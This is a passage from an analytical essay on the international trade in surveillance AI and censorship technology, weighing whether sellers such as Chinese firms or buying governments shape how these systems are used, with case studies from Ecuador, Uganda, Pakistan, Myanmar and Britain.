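Real systems can do better than either rate. CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, describes in *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) a police trial in Western Australia that scanned 1.38 million faces and produced nine wrong alerts. That rate, about 0.00065 per cent, would mean six or seven wrong alerts a day in the illustrative city. But the rate depends on the cameras, the length of the watchlist and the threshold, so the Australian figure may not hold in a buyer's own country.

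The retention period determines how much the police can learn about people they had no reason to watch. The city stores 30 million records if it keeps every scan for 30 days, and 365 million if it keeps them for 365 days. Each record is one sighting, so a commuter who passes four cameras a day accounts for 1,460 of them in a year. If the police become interested in a trade union organiser in December, a year of records lets them see which clinic, church or party office she visited in February, while 30 days of records go back only to November. The city could also immediately delete every face that matches nobody and store almost nothing. There are decent arguments for keeping images longer. For example, someone the police stop by mistake may need the footage to prove it.

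An audit log is tiny by comparison. If officers run 200 searches a day, a log of who searched, when, for whom and why gains 73,000 entries a year. Without it, an officer could look up a former partner or a journalist's source and leave no record for a judge to examine later. The log affects whether people can challenge what the police did to them, but it doesn't prevent searches, and someone still has to read it and act. New York police ran about 26,000 face searches and skipped a supervisor's check in a third of them, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026).

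### Hard cases

Two cities might buy this system with identical settings. In one, the police need a judge's approval for each search, and the judge can demand the log. In the other, the interior ministry runs everything alone. People in the second city are worse off, and Pitt could rightly say that the software doesn't explain the difference. There is evidence that the same imports are associated with different outcomes under different regimes. But a comparison that keeps the product fixed cannot show what the product contributes. That requires comparing different products under the same court. If the first city had bought a system without a log, its judge would have nothing to examine. In the second city, a log would change little, because no independent person could ask for it.

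This suggests that a supplier's choices matter most in countries where courts and newspapers have some power but the police don't consider rights when they buy AI systems, and less where nobody can check the police. Courts do not guarantee that police will use the technology well. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames wrongful arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, on police who treated possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of investigating further.

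A neutral database used for repression is a different problem. Suppose a ministry buys an ordinary database to hold identity card photographs, and the security service later uses it to name people at a demonstration. On van de Poel's account the database is like the bread knife, and it is also neutral by Miller's test, since storing photographs has an obvious innocent purpose. This result is worth accepting, because if a product took on the values of everyone who abused it, spreadsheets would be repressive too, and premise 2 would mean only that some governments mistreat people. The answer changes if the supplier's engineers return to connect the database to street cameras and teach officers to search crowds with it. They have then designed a new use and passed it on to others, which van de Poel treats as a redesign even if the database stays the same. Judging such a sale therefore requires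 knowing what the supplier did after delivery as well as what it delivered.

In Britain, the buyer of an AI system switched off a safeguard. Police chiefs had raised the match threshold for facial recognition searches of the national database to reduce the algorithm's bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent, according to Briefly's summary of an investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the chiefs restored a lower threshold. The laboratory found that at some settings the algorithm wrongly matched Black women almost 100 times as often as white women.

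The police had a reason, since a change that removes three-quarters of possible matches will probably miss some real offenders. The minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the government had already acted on the findings, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025). The Home Office's consultation cites tests that found no significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity at current police settings, but the Home Office and the police chiefs have refused to disclose the database's current threshold. According to DIGIT, the association of elected police commissioners said that nobody had shown harm in an individual case, but called this "more by luck than design".

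Van de Poel would say that the users had redesigned the system. The algorithm's maker played no visible part in the decision. An exporter that cared about wrongful arrests could ship its software with a strict threshold, but a foreign police force could lower it as easily as the British forces did. The exporter could instead lock in a minimum threshold, but police who wanted more leads might then buy from a competitor.

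## Surveillance AI and the choice between seller and buyer

British police chiefs lowered their match threshold because their own forces wanted more leads, and no supplier had to persuade them. If most governments that buy surveillance AI think the same way, the buyer decides most of the values in the finished system, and an exporter that insists on safeguards loses the sale. If Chinese companies and banks bring governments systems they would not otherwise have looked for, the seller's values count for more. The effect of the American retreat depends on whether buyers or sellers have more influence. Cutting grants to local watchdogs matters a good deal if buyers do, because it changes what a government can buy without opposition, but if sellers do, it matters more whether anyone makes a better offer.

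Researchers can't directly observe why a government buys surveillance AI, so they look at who buys from whom, and when. Sales that follow Chinese loans or match China's strategic interests suggest that the seller is driving the trade, while sales that follow a crime wave or a year of protests suggest that the buyer is.

### Early counts of the buyers

In 2019, Feldstein found surveillance AI in at least 75 of 176 countries. In his *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, the count was 97 of 179. Of those countries, 78 used facial recognition in public places, 69 had smart policing tools, 64 had smart or safe city platforms and 38 monitored social media. Some of the rise may come from the update's broader definition, which covers "big data" tools as well as AI, and from several more years of news reports.

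Feldstein (2022), in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, classed 52 of the 97 countries using AI surveillance as democracies, so dictators are far from the only customers. But he did not try to separate lawful from unlawful uses, and he counted a country with one pilot project the same as one with a national network. IPVM, a publication that covers the video surveillance industry, objected in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that Feldstein's 2019 index compared countries badly, especially China and the Western democracies, which use far less of the technology. It also found basic errors in the list of each country's key suppliers. Feldstein corrected some of the index in response.

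In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2020) asked whether sellers or buyers drove the trade. Her team searched company, government and press reports in four languages and found Chinese policing platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019. They counted only platforms that combine cameras, police records and other data for a command centre, so they excluded cities that had only bought Hikvision cameras. Three think-tank reports from 2018 and 2019 had found Chinese surveillance technology in 18, 43 and 52 countries, while Huawei claimed safe city customers in more than 100 countries and regions. Greitens thought the true number was probably between the think-tank counts and Huawei's, since Huawei had reason to exaggerate.

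She found evidence of both push and pull. Countries were more likely to adopt Chinese platforms if they mattered strategically to China or had high crime rates. How democratic a country was made little difference. France and Germany had such projects, as did Laos and Saudi Arabia. Push and pull could also combine in a single deal. In the Philippines, the interior department wanted cameras that would cut crime by 15 per cent, and a Chinese state bank agreed to lend about 94 per cent of the money.

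Greitens urged Washington to stop giving every country the same warning about China. The officials who chose these systems often worked for cities or regions, and many cared more about violent crime than about American rivalry with Beijing. This counts against premise 3, the claim that pressure helped decide the values in exported AI. Even when the United States was still pressing other governments, some of what it said did not address their reasons for buying.

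The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) also describes an interplay between seller and buyer, in which Beijing's promotion shapes adoption in poorer countries but each buyer has its own local ambitions. Greitens and two colleagues have since returned to the subject in the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025). A further paper she co-wrote, which the center announced in June 2026, counts at least 205 police and security cooperation agreements between China and more than 74 countries since 2006. This count is newer than those of surveillance platforms, but a cooperation agreement need not involve AI.

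### How the economists counted 1,636 deals

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of the trade by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They released an earlier version through Brookings, and the current one dates from April 2025. The *American Economic Review* has invited them to resubmit it, according to Kao's website.

The researchers started with the 1,300 sources that Feldstein had listed in 2019. Software extracted the seller, buyer, year and company from each source, and research assistants checked the results, which left 313 confirmed deals. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in Feldstein's report. Because a report about surveillance states might give them a biased list of companies, they repeated the search with 2,878 surveillance AI firms from a financial database. In total they found 1,636 deals between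 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China was the exporter in 250 of the deals and the United States in 215. In smart city projects, Germany came second, with 124 deals to China's 158.

The list includes sales to private companies, because the authors reason that governments often buy through local firms or can get access to what those firms own. It covers only deals that someone announced. American companies might announce fewer deals than Chinese ones to avoid embarrassing customers, though the authors found an American press release about a sale to Kuwait, and China's lead over other exporters looked much the same when they excluded the United States. The list omits contracts that both sides kept secret, which may be the ones that would worry critics most.

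The data include prices for only about 5 per cent of the deals. Among these, the typical Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million and the typical contract from elsewhere $21.5 million. The remaining deals all count the same, whether they cover a trial at one railway station or a system for a whole capital. The data also do not record how long a system kept images or who could search them, so they can show who bought from China but not whether a Chinese system favoured the state more than a Japanese one.

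### China's tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies

China is a large exporter in general, so a large number of surveillance deals proves little by itself. The economists compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, chosen for their links to fields such as robotics and genomics. They included only the 100 largest economies and recorded whether one country sold a product to another, not how much it sold. After adjusting for distance and the size of each economy, they found that China's lead over other exporters was 47 percentage points larger in surveillance AI than in the other goods.

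They then sorted countries by their score on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic to 10 for the most democratic, and grouped those below 7 as autocracies and weak democracies. China was almost exactly as likely to sell the other advanced goods to this group as to mature democracies, but it was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to this group. The estimate is imprecise (coefficient 0.222, standard error 0.103), and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points.

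American exports had no such tilt, with a coefficient of −0.015 and a standard error of 0.077. In a combined analysis of Chinese and American sales, the Chinese tilt exceeded the American one by 32 points, with a standard error of 10. The evidence that the two countries' customers differed is fairly strong, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

Despite the tilt, China's deals split almost evenly between mature democracies and everyone else. The average mature democracy in the sample made about 18 purchases from all suppliers, against 8.5 for the average autocracy or weak democracy, no doubt partly because it was richer. This probably explains why Greitens saw little connection between democracy and adoption. She looked at which countries had Chinese platforms, whereas the economists asked which countries bought more Chinese surveillance AI than their wealth and other purchases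 from China would predict.

One large customer can also change the result of such comparisons. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* summarises research on all of Huawei's contracts with foreign governments, most of them for ordinary telecoms. Slightly more of the money came from democracies than from autocracies, but only because Indonesia, the largest customer at about $391 million, counted as a democracy. The American rights group Freedom House rated only one of the 20 largest recipients, Costa Rica, as "Free".

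To check whether regime type was what set these buyers apart, Beraja and colleagues ran the same test on 167 other characteristics of importing countries. Some mattered a great deal, including the size of the labour force and energy production, but few were associated with as large an increase in Chinese surveillance sales as an undemocratic government was.

### Companies that refused to sell

American companies might have sold less to autocracies because some had promised not to. Three of the 23 American firms in the data had announced bans. IBM refused to sell facial recognition to certain types of regime, Microsoft to police departments, and Google to any government. Microsoft's ban came first, in 2018, when the issue was becoming politically contentious.

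The bans can't have created the difference between the two countries, because American sales already leaned towards mature democracies by 23 points, with a standard error of about 10, in deals from 2017 or earlier. The same check gave a similar result for China, with a tilt of 17 points, but that figure is less trustworthy. It and the estimates around it match, to the third decimal place, those from a separate check that used only the deals from Feldstein's sources, which could be a copying error.

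If American sales favoured mature democracies before 2018 but showed no such tilt over the whole period, then American sellers must have found relatively more customers among autocracies and weak democracies after 2017, even as three of the best-known companies stepped back. The pre-2018 figures cover fewer than half of the deals, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Still, American companies were not steadily withdrawing from this market before Washington changed course in 2025.

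The bans are among the better evidence that public concern can change what sellers do, which premise 3 requires. They are weaker evidence about foreign policy, because the paper does not trace them to diplomats, and companies also worry about customers, staff and courts at home. Twenty other American firms in the data had announced no such ban, so a police force that Microsoft turned away could go to one of them or to a seller in another country.

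### Chinese money

Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. They should have been if Beijing were pushing the technology on governments that depend on it. Controlling for aid reduced China's tilt only from 22.2 points to 21.8, and separating aid into types gave a similar result. The closest thing to a connection was with direct financing, where a country one standard deviation above the average was 3.6 points more likely to buy, with a standard error of 2.1. In that version the tilt fell to just under 20 points.

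This makes it unlikely that China won its customers through overall aid. It does not rule out cheap loans for the cameras themselves, as in the Philippines, because total aid also includes roads, clinics and dams. The authors say they cannot directly test whether the Chinese government quietly subsidises sales to friendly regimes.

A commercial explanation also has some support. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those that had invested little in their own AI bought more from China. A government with no local supplier has to buy abroad, and China may simply have offered a suitable product at a suitable price.

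### Purchases in years of unrest

The study's best evidence of pull from buyers is the timing of their purchases. It measures unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports around the world, and compares each country with itself in different years. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, the chance that it would buy Chinese surveillance AI that year was 7.3 percentage points higher (standard error 4.1). Allowing for each country's own trend over time, the increase was 9.4 points (standard error 4.7). Both estimates are only about twice their standard error or less, so they are suggestive, but a few different deals could change them.

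Purchases had not been rising before the unrest, which makes it less likely that the protests merely coincided with heavy buying already under way. Unrest brought no increase in mature democracies. Purchases of other advanced Chinese goods did not increase either, and Chinese construction and infrastructure investment did not follow unrest, but arms purchases from China did. This looks like the buying pattern of governments that feel threatened.

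The pattern has some weak points. The definition of unrest is very broad, covering threats, investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence. The rise also appears only in the year of the unrest. A city-wide camera contract can take more than a year to negotiate, so some governments may have rushed to finish a deal they were already discussing.

It is also unclear whether frightened governments want Chinese systems in particular or will take whatever surveillance they can get. The paper reports no comparable rise in purchases from the United States, the only other seller with enough deals to test. But its estimate for American sales is positive and imprecise (0.110, with a standard error of 0.152), which is consistent with either no rise or a substantial one.

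### The seller's part in the design

A buyer can only choose from what sellers have already made. To trace how Chinese facial recognition developed, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches local governments' contracts with AI firms to records of unrest across China over about a decade. Local unrest led officials to buy more facial recognition, and those purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts then produced more new software for both government and commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

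The paper suggests two reasons for the firms' success. Police departments were large and reliable customers, and they gave the firms training data that few competitors could get, such as video from street cameras. Foreign buyers then get a product that the firms improved while working for the Chinese police. On this account, the seller has shaped the system even if the buyer contacts the seller first, as the Thai official quoted by Feldstein said his country had to.

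This is probably the best way to reconcile push and pull, and it offers some support for premise 2, that exported AI carries values. Chinese officials' worries about protest influenced which firms grew and what they learned to do well. But it is still an inference that this influence reaches foreign police through the systems they buy. Companies can remove or add functions for export, and a list of deals doesn't show which functions a buyer received. An algorithm that recognises faces accurately because it was trained on Chinese street video may be just as useful for finding a lost child as for identifying a protester.

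### Declining elections

The economists also studied elections in countries that bought surveillance AI from China in years of high unrest. They used a global election dataset to build an index covering fairness, media bias, violence and the presence of monitors, and measured how it changed between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, buying one standard deviation more in those years was associated with a fall of 0.556 in the index (standard error 0.209), nearly as large as the typical spread between such countries. Mature democracies that bought the same technology showed no consistent decline.

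The paper explicitly declines to conclude that Chinese cameras damage elections. It describes the purchases and the decline in elections as "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards tighter control. If a president facing large protests decides to stay in power at any cost, he may bar an opposition candidate, buy weapons and order a camera network. The cameras and the worse election will then appear together in the data even if nobody ever switches the cameras on. A less careful summary appeared above an opinion article by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman on the New Zealand site interest.co.nz. It presented them as concluding that Chinese facial recognition exports "are eroding democratic institutions".

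Two other results support the cautious reading. When autocracies and weak democracies bought from the United States in years of unrest, their elections also got worse, by 0.671 on the index, though this estimate is noisier, with a standard error of 0.360. If something specific to Chinese equipment caused the decline, American equipment should be associated with a smaller one, and there is no sign of that. For smart city purchases from China alone, the deals closest to what police and city governments order, the estimated decline falls to 0.206, which is smaller than its standard error of 0.240. The paper describes this result as similar but smaller, which overstates the similarity.

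The index partly measures democratic norm promotion itself. A country scores higher if Western observers attended its election, and another item records whether an outside power cut off its aid or threatened to. This matters particularly for the American retreat, because a country can lose points when Western observers stop coming, even if it runs its elections exactly as before. Anyone who repeats the study with data from after 2025 will have to remove those items first.

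The paper's last comparison looks at how many countries became full democracies. Of the 21 that had bought an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest, one did (about 5 per cent). Of the 23 that had bought less, five did (about 22 per cent). The authors acknowledge that the sample is small. If the six new democracies had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, one or none would have been in the heavy-buying group about 11 per cent of the time. The result fits the fear that surveillance helps autocrats survive, but it also fits the possibility that determined autocrats both buy more cameras and are harder to remove.

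### Before the retreat

All the deals in the study date from 2021 or earlier, when the United States still spent heavily on democracy aid and its diplomats criticised rigged elections. American pressure did not prevent China from acquiring customers among autocracies and weak democracies. It might have made the trade smaller, but the economists did not set out to test that.

The study's closest test added American aid to its analysis of American exports. Countries that received more aid from Washington were about 3 percentage points less likely to buy American surveillance AI, with a standard error of 2.5, so the true difference may well be zero. The estimate counts aid of every kind, including food and medicine, and does not cover purchases from China. A more useful test would match the list of deals with grants to newspapers, courts and rights groups, and compare what governments bought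 before and after those grants stopped. Testing the 2025 cuts this way will require several more years of contracts.

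## Digital Silk Road contracts and the training and laws that come with them

If a sale passes on values, it probably does so through details such as the contract terms, the training of operators and the supplier's staff in the control room. Lists of deals leave these details out, and the parties seldom publish them. Erie and Streinz (2021) found in *The Beijing Effect* that most of the agreements behind the Digital Silk Road remain secret, for reasons ranging from commercial confidentiality to national security. Loan records, leaks and interviews fill some of the gaps.

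### One deal, step by step

Ecuador's emergency service, ECU-911, which handles emergency calls and runs a national network of street cameras, is one of the easier deals to follow. *Cooperation Between Ecuador and China in Security Technologies* (Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, 2023), which draws on interviews with people involved, reports that Ecuador's own authorities led the design. In other countries, a diplomatic agreement can come before a contract. By 2019, China had signed Digital Silk Road agreements with about 16 countries. These agreements are not binding and mostly cover broadband, e-commerce and investment. One set of principles that China launched with six partners also encourages governments to share "legislative experience", which could pass on ideas about how a state should control data.

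Ecuador signed the main contract in December 2011 with CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned electronics exporter whose parent company is a defence contractor. About $240 million for the project probably came out of a much larger loan from the China Development Bank, according to *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911*, a record by AidData, whose researchers track Chinese lending. The interest rate on the larger loan was fixed at 7.159 per cent for eight years. As security, Ecuador's state oil company had to sell at least 72,000 barrels of oil a day to PetroChina, which paid into an account at the Chinese bank. That account always had to hold at least 130 per cent of the next repayment.

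These terms are strict, but they protect the lender's money and have nothing to do with how police use cameras. Ecuador had defaulted on its bonds in 2008 and may have had few better offers. The financing is more relevant to values because it determined who would build the system. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) argues that the financing tied the country to CEIEC and Huawei and left little room for independent audits. The law firm CMS, in *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026), describes similar ties between Chinese loans and Chinese suppliers in Africa. Such arrangements are normal, and Western export credit agencies also lend money to sell their own countries' goods. But if the loan determines the supplier, the government may skip the open tender that would have shown outsiders what the police were ordering.

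The supplier then installs a turnkey system, ready to use on delivery. In Lahore, Pakistan, the police authority liked Huawei because it offered an integrated solution. The $84.7 million contract, awarded in 2016, covered some 10,000 cameras. Suppliers of all nationalities like to sell bundles, but a bundle lets the supplier decide much of how the parts connect. In Ecuador, Chinese software determined where the data went. Lahore's camera cabinets contained undisclosed WiFi transmitters, perhaps for an innocent reason such as maintenance. A careful buyer would assess the effects on residents' rights before installation, but a government has little reason to pay for such a study if no law requires it.

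Training can convey political values when it goes beyond technical tasks, such as replacing a server, to judgments about which gatherings deserve an alert. In 2015 China agreed to donate $15.4 million of equipment to ECU-911, and AidData records that the agreement included technical training for the people running the system. *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (2024), by the American democracy group International Republican Institute, lists Huawei, Hikvision and the digital forensics company Meiya Pico as firms that offer training, but their names alone do not show what they teach.

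Maintenance lasts longest and gives the supplier the most influence after the sale. Autonomía Digital describes ECU-911 as having closed protocols, conditional maintenance and little ability to run without the foreign supplier. Many customers of Western software companies could make the same complaint. Updates that add functions raise a separate problem. A legislature might debate a camera network that counts cars, and a later update could let the network search for faces without a new contract or vote.

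### Huawei's staff in Uganda and Zambia

Suppliers' engineers often work inside a customer's offices, and the best-known allegation against Huawei concerns what they did there. In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that six Ugandan intelligence officers had spent days trying to read the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer turned opposition leader. According to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Wall Street Journal claims Huawei Technologies staff helped Zambia & Uganda*, their spyware failed, so they asked for help from Huawei employees working in the same offices. The technicians allegedly got them into one of Wine's WhatsApp groups. In Zambia, Huawei staff allegedly helped the government access the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and police tracked and arrested the bloggers.

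Huawei rejected the report completely. A spokesman said an internal investigation had cleared its employees and that the company had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities, to do so". Its lawyer wrote to the newspaper to complain, and both governments denied the story, as Klein reported in *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*.

The newspaper relied on senior security officials who said they had worked directly with the technicians. The officials had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed their own services, but outsiders cannot easily check their account or Huawei's internal investigation. The reporters did not find that Beijing was involved or that Huawei as a company knew, according to SiliconANGLE's *Huawei employees allegedly helped African governments spy on opponents* (2019). Even if every detail is right, the Ugandans chose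 the target and asked for help, and Huawei's contribution was having skilled staff in the building who were willing to give it.

Uganda's police also bought a $126 million facial recognition system from Huawei, but the officers did not need it to read Wine's messages. They could also have found help outside Huawei. Woodhams (2019) notes in *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* that researchers had found traces of Pegasus spyware in both countries. In 2013, Ethiopia had bought British spyware that infected people's devices by using a picture of an opposition group as bait.

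### Ecuador's cameras and the intelligence service

Ecuador set up ECU-911 to bring its emergency services onto one platform, and even its critics accept that coordination improved. *ECU911 System in Ecuador*, published on the Belt and Road Portal, China's official site for the initiative, partly attributes a 23 per cent fall in the serious crimes the service handled between mid-2015 and mid-2016 to the system's cameras. But Ecuador was also opening criminal investigation offices and reorganising its security institutions around that time, according to a favourable case study by the Global Partnership for Effective Development Co-operation (2021). So the cameras' own effect is unclear.

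In 2019 the *New York Times* found that footage from ECU-911, Ecuador's emergency service, also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a reputation for persecuting the opposition. Global Voices' *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (2022) recounts that in April 2019 President Lenín Moreno said ECU-911 had been an instrument of espionage under the previous government. Moreno had fallen out bitterly with his predecessor, Rafael Correa, and had a strong motive to discredit him, but it is still unusual for a president to admit that his country's emergency service has spied on people.

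None of this shows that China built spying into the system. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane conclude that Ecuador adapted Chinese technology to its own needs, and that the claim that it imported an authoritarian model is unsubstantiated. Their evidence is about who designed the system, and they could be right even if the intelligence service had full access, since an Ecuadorean official may have asked for that connection. However, Venezuela, Bolivia and Angola bought replicas of the network, according to TechNode (2019). If that is accurate, CEIEC was selling a fairly standard product, and local adaptation explains only part of what Ecuador's system could do.

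### The Geedge leak

The evidence about Geedge Networks is stronger because much of it comes from the company's own files. Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's Great Firewall, founded the Beijing company in 2018. *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (Global Voices, 2025) describes how journalists and rights groups spent almost a year examining more than 100,000 leaked Geedge documents and published their findings in September 2025. Geedge's main product monitors and filters all the web traffic that passes through it, along with attempts to get around the censorship. The files show that Geedge sells abroad a system like the one Chinese censors use at home, though the product is not facial recognition and filtering need not involve AI.

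Kazakhstan was the first foreign government to buy Geedge's censorship system. Ethiopia followed around 2021, after war broke out in Tigray, and Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023. Myanmar's junta used the system to block 55 apps, including Signal, WhatsApp and tools for evading censorship. Internet providers have to install the equipment in their own networks, and leaked documents list Safaricom in Ethiopia and Frontiir and Ooredoo in Myanmar among Geedge's partners, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025).

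InterSecLab, a research group that studied the files, found that Geedge's employees managed foreign systems remotely from China after selling them, and that the company shared data on its clients' internet users with students at a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory. Buyers do not have to accept either practice to get a working filter.

Meanwhile, Geedge was testing new functions in Xinjiang. One maps a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups and browsing. Another sends an alert when a chosen person changes SIM card, makes an international call or enters a particular area. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, says software updates let foreign customers "inherit" functions first tested in China. This is the most direct route by which Chinese policing priorities could reach another country, but the possibility doesn't prove that Ethiopia or Pakistan received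 the Xinjiang tools.

Pakistan complicates the story because the demand for surveillance was its own and companies from democracies helped to meet it. Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) found that the country's first national firewall, installed in 2018, used technology from the Canadian company Sandvine. Geedge replaced it in 2023 with a version that also used components from Niagara Networks of the United States and Thales of France. A separate system for tapping phones and internet use came from the German firm Utimaco through an Emirati company, and Amnesty says it lets the state spy on more than four million people at a time.

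Global Voices says the Canadian company Sandvine left Pakistan under pressure from American sanctions. The United States did not put Sandvine on its trade blacklist until February 2024, so fear of penalties is a more likely explanation than the penalties themselves. After Sandvine withdrew, Geedge built on its hardware and improved the government's ability to detect and block censorship-evading tools.

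Geedge, China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator did not respond to The Globe and Mail's questions. Thales said its product only protects software licences and has nothing to do with surveillance. Frontiir, which had received investment from Denmark, Norway and the UK, denied helping with censorship. Pakistan's government did not answer any of Amnesty's letters, and German and Canadian export officials acknowledged the letters they received but did not answer the questions.

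### Eleven African countries in 2026

The most recent large study, published in March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, estimates that 11 African countries spent $2 billion on smart city surveillance. Chinese companies supplied all 11, according to the South China Morning Post. ADF Magazine (2026), a publication of the US military's Africa Command, reports that Nigeria spent the most, $470 million, and has 10,000 smart cameras, compared with 6,000 in Egypt and about 5,000 in Algeria and Uganda. CMS puts spending at $219 million in Kenya and $456 million in Mauritius, which has about 1.3 million people and so spent roughly $350 per person.

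Nigeria's system cost about $47,000 per camera, compared with about $8,500 in Lahore. The packages are not identical, and one may include far more cabling, computing and buildings than the other. Without the full contracts, taxpayers can't tell whether the extra money bought anything useful, and secrecy can hide waste or corruption as easily as intrusive functions.

The researchers concluded that governments often used the systems against political opponents, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists, without adequate legal oversight. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the study, argues that the surveillance is not "legal, necessary or proportionate" for keeping people safe. But because all 11 countries bought from China, the survey is better evidence of weak oversight than of the supplier's influence. Governments are still buying the systems, and Guinea agreed to a $56 million deal in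 the same month, according to ADF Magazine.

### Does Chinese law come with the equipment?

A country that buys Chinese equipment might also copy Chinese rules about data. Erie and Streinz call this combination the Beijing Effect, after the better-known Brussels Effect, in which companies follow European law even outside Europe. A company that must obey the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to reach European customers may find it simpler to apply the same rules everywhere. China's data laws don't give foreign companies the same incentive. China's influence comes from governments that admire its control over data, from Chinese firms that build other countries' networks, and from Chinese lobbying in international institutions, including standards bodies.

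Governments are attracted by "data sovereignty", the idea that a state should control data within its borders. Erie and Streinz think most poorer countries cannot achieve this by buying from China, because real control requires control of the companies that build and run the networks, and those companies answer in varying degrees to the Chinese Communist Party. Geedge's remote management of its customers' systems, which came to light after they wrote, fits their argument. Depending on American providers poses a similar problem, since American agencies can also demand data from them.

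Researchers who did fieldwork in Pakistan between 2017 and 2020 reject the popular theory that China exports a ready-made system of digital authoritarianism. They found what they call congruence, meaning that Pakistan already wanted much of what China offered. Pakistani law lets investigators search and seize data without a judge's approval and requires internet providers to keep users' data for at least a year. A draft data protection bill in 2020 required consent before anyone processed a person's data, but exempted processing for any function conferred by any law.

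Pakistan's telecommunications law of 1996 authorised the government to monitor communications and limited encryption, twenty years before Huawei won the Lahore contract. Pakistan did imitate China to some extent. In 2012, Lahore judges cited China and Islamic countries as examples for laws against blasphemous content online. The government asked for bids to build a national web filter that year, but activists shamed five leading technology companies into not bidding. Two Chinese firms and a Canadian one kept quiet, and the Canadian firm eventually supplied a modified filter.

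Elsewhere, the equipment and the law often come from different places. Kenya and Uganda passed data protection acts with clear European influence in 2019 while using Huawei cameras, and Ecuador followed in 2021. Mauritius, which has many cameras, rewrote its act in 2017 to bring it close to the GDPR. Three of the six countries that joined China's digital economy principles, Serbia, Thailand and Turkey, also have data protection laws based largely on European ones. Hungary signed a Digital Silk Road plan with China in 2019 while the GDPR applied there in full. Neither government had published the plan when Erie and Streinz wrote.

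Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law requires companies to store some data inside the country, much as China's does, but Vietnam's army-owned mobile operator, Viettel, kept Huawei out of its first 5G networks. A government can evidently copy Chinese law without relying on Chinese equipment, and many governments buy the equipment without copying the law. The Beijing Effect describes Pakistan reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what buyers' parliaments will pass in general.

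A European-style law may do little to restrain the police. Such laws usually contain exceptions for national security, and the African survey found inadequate oversight in countries including Kenya, Uganda and Mauritius. A ministry that can exempt its camera network gains the reputation of having a modern privacy law while changing little about its surveillance. To tell whether a law affects police practice, researchers would need to know whether a regulator has ever inspected a control room or ordered officers to delete images.

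### China's case for selling without conditions

China presents its AI exports as help for countries that richer ones have neglected. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published at a Shanghai conference that July, China promises to respect national sovereignty and help the Global South develop AI "in line with their national conditions". It also proposes shared infrastructure, joint laboratories and training, and wants the UN to be the main channel for international rules. A follow-up plan from July 2026 adds measures to improve access to data, computing power and open-source technology, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

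The case is reasonable for a finance minister whose capital has no working emergency number. Western lenders have long attached conditions that voters in the borrowing country never chose, and the borrower's own courts and parliament have a better claim to set rules for its police than a foreign bank does. The Action Plan also addresses abuse by supporting strict enforcement of privacy protection, the removal of bias, regular safety assessments and ways to trace the misuse of AI. A company that followed it closely would not share a client's internet data with students. But the plan includes no way to enforce these measures, and while it encourages smart cities, it mentions neither human rights nor the police.

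The deals also come with conditions. Ecuador had to sell oil to a Chinese company, and African borrowers often have to buy Chinese equipment. But China sets no conditions on how buyers treat their own residents. Its diplomacy is still not politically neutral. *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road* (Carrozza, 2025), a study of Chinese-language texts, found that official discourse presents the Digital Silk Road as a way to promote China's vision of cyber sovereignty, in contrast with Western models.

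Some critics go further and argue that having no conditions is itself a value. *Chinese Surveillance Tools in Africa*, a University of Oxford brief, argues that the phrase "no strings attached" makes China look generous and obscures a bias towards state actors. The brief also gives weight to African governments' own wish to build up their capacity.

The critics are right about the effect in at least some countries. A seller that sets no rules on use lets the buyer decide how to use the technology. In Mauritius, the buyer is an elected government that has to face voters and judges. In Myanmar, it was a junta that had overthrown an elected government two years earlier and could not reasonably be expected to use a tool for blocking apps with restraint, so the contract strengthened the people who had ended self-government there. China's argument that such contracts respect self-government therefore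 holds only where governments represent the people they rule.

But this value is not unique to China. Canadian and German companies also sold to Pakistan's government, whose agencies often ignored existing legal safeguards, and Amnesty criticises European and North American states as well as China for failing to control such exports. One of Erie and Streinz's interviewees in Pakistan regarded Western companies as stricter about local law, but following the law does not protect people from surveillance that the law allows. Chinese suppliers would differ in substance only if their competitors' governments set conditions on use and enforced them.

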